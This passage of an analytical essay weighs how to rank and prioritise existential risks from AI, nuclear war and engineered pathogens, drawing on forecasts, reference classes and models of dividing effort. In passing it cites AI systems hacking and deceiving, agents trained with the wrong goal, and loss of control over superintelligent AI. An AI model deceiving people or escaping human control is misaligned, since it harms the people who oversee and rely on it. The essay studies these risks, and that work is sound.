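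If Grilo is right about the familiar threats, a new technology could be the dominant threat even if it were very unlikely to cause extinction. One with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction each year would account for more than 99.999% of the combined risk from itself and nuclear war. Grilo's allowance for unknown unknowns can't easily cover such a technology, because he built it into estimates for nuclear war, asteroids, volcanoes, conventional war and terrorism.

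But "some powerful new technology" is a class of threats. If ten technologies were equally dangerous, the class could account for nearly all the risk while each technology accounted for no more than a tenth. Cotton-Barratt's view therefore supports looking for threats among new technologies, but it doesn't show that only one or two of them matter.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

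The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that nobody can give a government good reason to believe any particular probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider whether a forecaster could persuade a sceptic using past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgement.

Asteroid forecasts combine past cases with theory. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, while physics and nuclear test data indicate how large an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. For AI, people have proposed extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

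That leaves judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk from AI at between 0.25% and 12%. If we use the superforecasters' medians for nuclear war and engineered pathogens, AI accounts for 75% to 99% of the combined risk from the three threats. But at least a quarter of the superforecasters gave AI a probability close to zero, which would put nuclear war first.

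Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not be enough to show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

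The figure of a hundred million questions overstates the difficulty, because it applies to two forecasters who answer different questions, only 1% of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If those questions were all about events with a probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. People could therefore discover that someone habitually exaggerates small risks. They still couldn't tell whether someone who is accurate about rare floods or market crashes would also be accurate about AI, which is the more serious part of the objection.

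Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to fill the gap with cases in which a more capable species appeared. For example, he considered the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. He then combined the reference classes with weights that depended partly on his intuition. The past cases are evidence, but the answer still depends on a judgement of how closely AI resembles them.

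Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied with two points that seem right. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and good policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

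Their objection to using a ranking applies mainly to governments, which they say must justify costly restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A charity, for example, can act on a guess that AI accounts for three quarters of the risk without forcing anyone else to accept that guess.

### Small disasters and unprecedented ones

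In *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published in From the New World, the writer Brian Chau criticises the assumption that if a kind of disaster has happened on a small scale, one that is orders of magnitude larger must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. He has in mind people who doubt every specific story of an AI catastrophe but still put the overall chance of one at a few per cent.

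Chau argues that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, twenty fair coins all land heads less than once in a million tries, and forty less than once in a trillion. He also argues from history that past scientific and industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns well before they produced anything like superintelligence.

He is right that precedent sets no minimum probability for a threat. A minimum would also make risk look more evenly spread than it is. If we gave each of twenty threats a probability of at least 1%, and their true probabilities were all lower, each would appear to make up 5% of the total risk.

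The coin example is less helpful for estimating AI risk, because we know how fair coins behave. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all forty coins have heads on both sides, the chance of forty heads is about 1 in 1,000, a billion times the figure for fair coins. Chau attributes a similar objection to the AI researcher Neel Nanda, that people's reasoning is too fallible to justify such tiny probabilities. He answers that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone finds contrary evidence or a definite flaw. That is reasonable for coins that people have tossed many times, but less so for a technology that could differ from earlier ones in the respect that matters.

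Chau also argues that probabilities can approach 1, but his argument doesn't establish whether the probability of catastrophe from AI is near 0 or near 1. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that advanced AI makes catastrophe almost certain, and a 98% chance that it is harmless, should put the risk at about 2%. One reader of his essay got a low percentage by adding up specific scenarios, such as an AI agent trained with the wrong goal and a person who deliberately builds a destructive system. That estimate doesn't depend on any general minimum probability, although the reader wondered whether reluctance to say zero had influenced the individual figures.

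### When specific evidence outweighs a general prior

Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid and calculated that it would hit the Earth in twelve years. Nobody would object that such impacts are extremely rare. Astronomers would be so unlikely to get that result for a harmless asteroid that it would outweigh the low base rate of impacts.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the prior. Raising a probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 takes evidence about 110 times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. Grilo's general prior for war, which he extended in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, was 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. Raising that to 1 in 10,000 a year would take a ratio of about 1.6 billion, more than ten million times the ratio in the first example. Knowledge of what a new weapon can do could in principle be evidence that strong, because the prior comes from wars fought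 without it, but a loose analogy could not.

Steinhardt's test, which asks whether a new threat shares properties with past causes of catastrophe, provides evidence of intermediate strength. Suppose 1 technology in 1,000 causes a global catastrophe, and nine in ten of the catastrophic ones copy themselves. If only 1% of harmless technologies do, learning that a new technology copies itself raises its probability of causing a catastrophe to about 1 in 12. If 30% of harmless technologies do, the probability rises only to about 1 in 330.

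Steinhardt thinks AI's combination of properties is rare. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, he notes that humans evolved to coordinate in groups of around 150, while AI systems might learn to coordinate in groups of any size. But if the combination is rare, few past technologies share it, so we can't measure what share of them were harmless.

More than one or two threats also pass the test. Steinhardt's list of modern dangers includes AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, nanotechnology, climate change and mass surveillance. AI stands out partly because it could worsen other dangers, for example by causing unemployment that leads to political unrest. In his 25-year forecast, AI accounts for two thirds of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but its share of existential risk may be different.

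#### The evidence in 2026

The latest nuclear evidence points mostly towards higher risk. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. The total has fallen since the Cold War, but the institute expects it to start rising. The New START treaty expired in February, leaving American and Russian nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). But the Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relays a report from November that the three countries were discussing limits on AI in their nuclear arsenals. In the example with two threats, doubling the nuclear risk would still leave the technology with 88% of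 the twenty-year total, and the nuclear risk would have to rise to 15 times its level to equal the technology's.

The new evidence on AI and engineered pathogens concerns what the technology can do. In the June discussion of titotal's post, the commenter Jack_S added research on whether AI helps people engineer pandemics to the evidence of hacking and deception by AI systems. None of this evidence measures the chance of extinction. It also makes each threat's share of the risk harder to separate, because AI that helps someone build a pathogen raises the risk from engineered pandemics, and AI in nuclear command could raise the risk from nuclear war. The evidence supports ranking new technologies first more than it supports any exact division of the risk between them.

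### Dividing the effort

titotal thinks it "straight up crazy" to put all our effort into one existential risk when we know so little. Whether that is right depends partly on how much each additional person achieves. MaxReith, a commenter, proposed a simple model in which each person works on one threat, people's errors about the threats are independent, and every additional person reduces the chosen threat's risk. If the thousandth person achieves as much as the first, letting people follow their separate rankings is no better than sending everyone to the threat with the highest combined estimate. If later people achieve less, spreading out is better.

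The table shows how much this matters when a group of people divides its work between the risk from the technology and the risk from nuclear war. In the earlier example, these twenty-year risks are 3.0% and 0.2%, respectively. We assume that both are equally easy to reduce.

| What the nth person achieves, relative to the first | Best share of people on the technology |
|---|---|
| The same | 100% |
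| 1/√n | 99.6% |
| 1/n | 94% |
| 1/n² | 79% |

If returns fall as 1/n, the best division of people matches the division of risk. Effort should be more concentrated than the risk if returns fall more slowly than this, and less concentrated if they fall faster. Even in the last row, most people should work on the larger threat.

A funder with one more grant to give also has to consider what others already fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund splits its money between AI and biosecurity 12 to 1, while the ratio of Ord's estimates of the two risks is 3 to 1. If all funders divided their money as the Fund does, the return on an extra dollar was inversely proportional to the amount already spent, and both threats were equally easy to reduce, the next dollar would do four times as much good in biosecurity as in AI.

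Another commenter, simon, pointed out that diminishing returns matter for a whole movement but may not matter to one person whose contribution is small. He suggested a different reason to spread money. A funder known to give everything to whatever looks most dangerous will attract biased information, even from people who don't mean to mislead.

Some institutions divide their effort without first agreeing on the probabilities. A participant in the discussion quoted a 2021 interview in which Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, described two teams. One focused on existential risk because of philosophical arguments, while the other compared hundreds of nearer-term projects by how much they improved lives per dollar. Cotra thought an institution shouldn't stake everything on the conclusions of such arguments, though she did not claim a rigorous philosophical case for the division.

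A threat's share of the total risk can matter more than its absolute probability in these decisions. David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) analyses a model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk, r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever r is. When r is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more risk, but humanity is also less likely to survive later centuries, and the two effects cancel. Removing a threat that accounts for 53% of this century's risk is therefore worth 0.53v, whether the total risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 6,000.

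Reducing this century's risk can be worth much more if we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will later fall. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.01% afterwards. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, but only about three if it lasts twenty. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. The total amount to spend on near-term risk therefore depends on how long the danger lasts and how far risk then falls, even if the best way to divide that amount among threats does not.

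Jack_S argued that uncertainty about a threat is a reason to study it, because good research could change what many other people work on. The value of such research depends on whether it could change the ranking of threats. If a full effort would halve whichever risk we target, and nuclear war's risk is 0.2%, then targeting nuclear war would reduce its risk by 0.1 percentage points.

- A new technology has a 50% chance of posing a 6% risk and is otherwise harmless. Its average risk is 3%, so we would target it anyway. Learning the truth first would increase the risk we expect to remove by only about 3%.
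- A more speculative threat has a 1% chance of posing a 10% risk and is otherwise harmless. Its average risk is 0.1%, so we would target nuclear war instead. Learning the truth first would increase the risk we expect to remove by about half.

This favours research on uncertain threats that might prove greater than the top-ranked one, and on the top-ranked one itself when its lead is small. But both examples assume that research gives a definite answer, and few participants in the tournament changed their minds about AI after four months of argument.

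Smaller questions may be easier to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting AI's performance on particular tasks and its economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on these. But the milestones have to be meaningful. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but only because the question defined this as passing graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. For deciding how to divide effort between AI and biosecurity, it would be more useful to know whether people without laboratory training can make a dangerous virus with an AI system's help.
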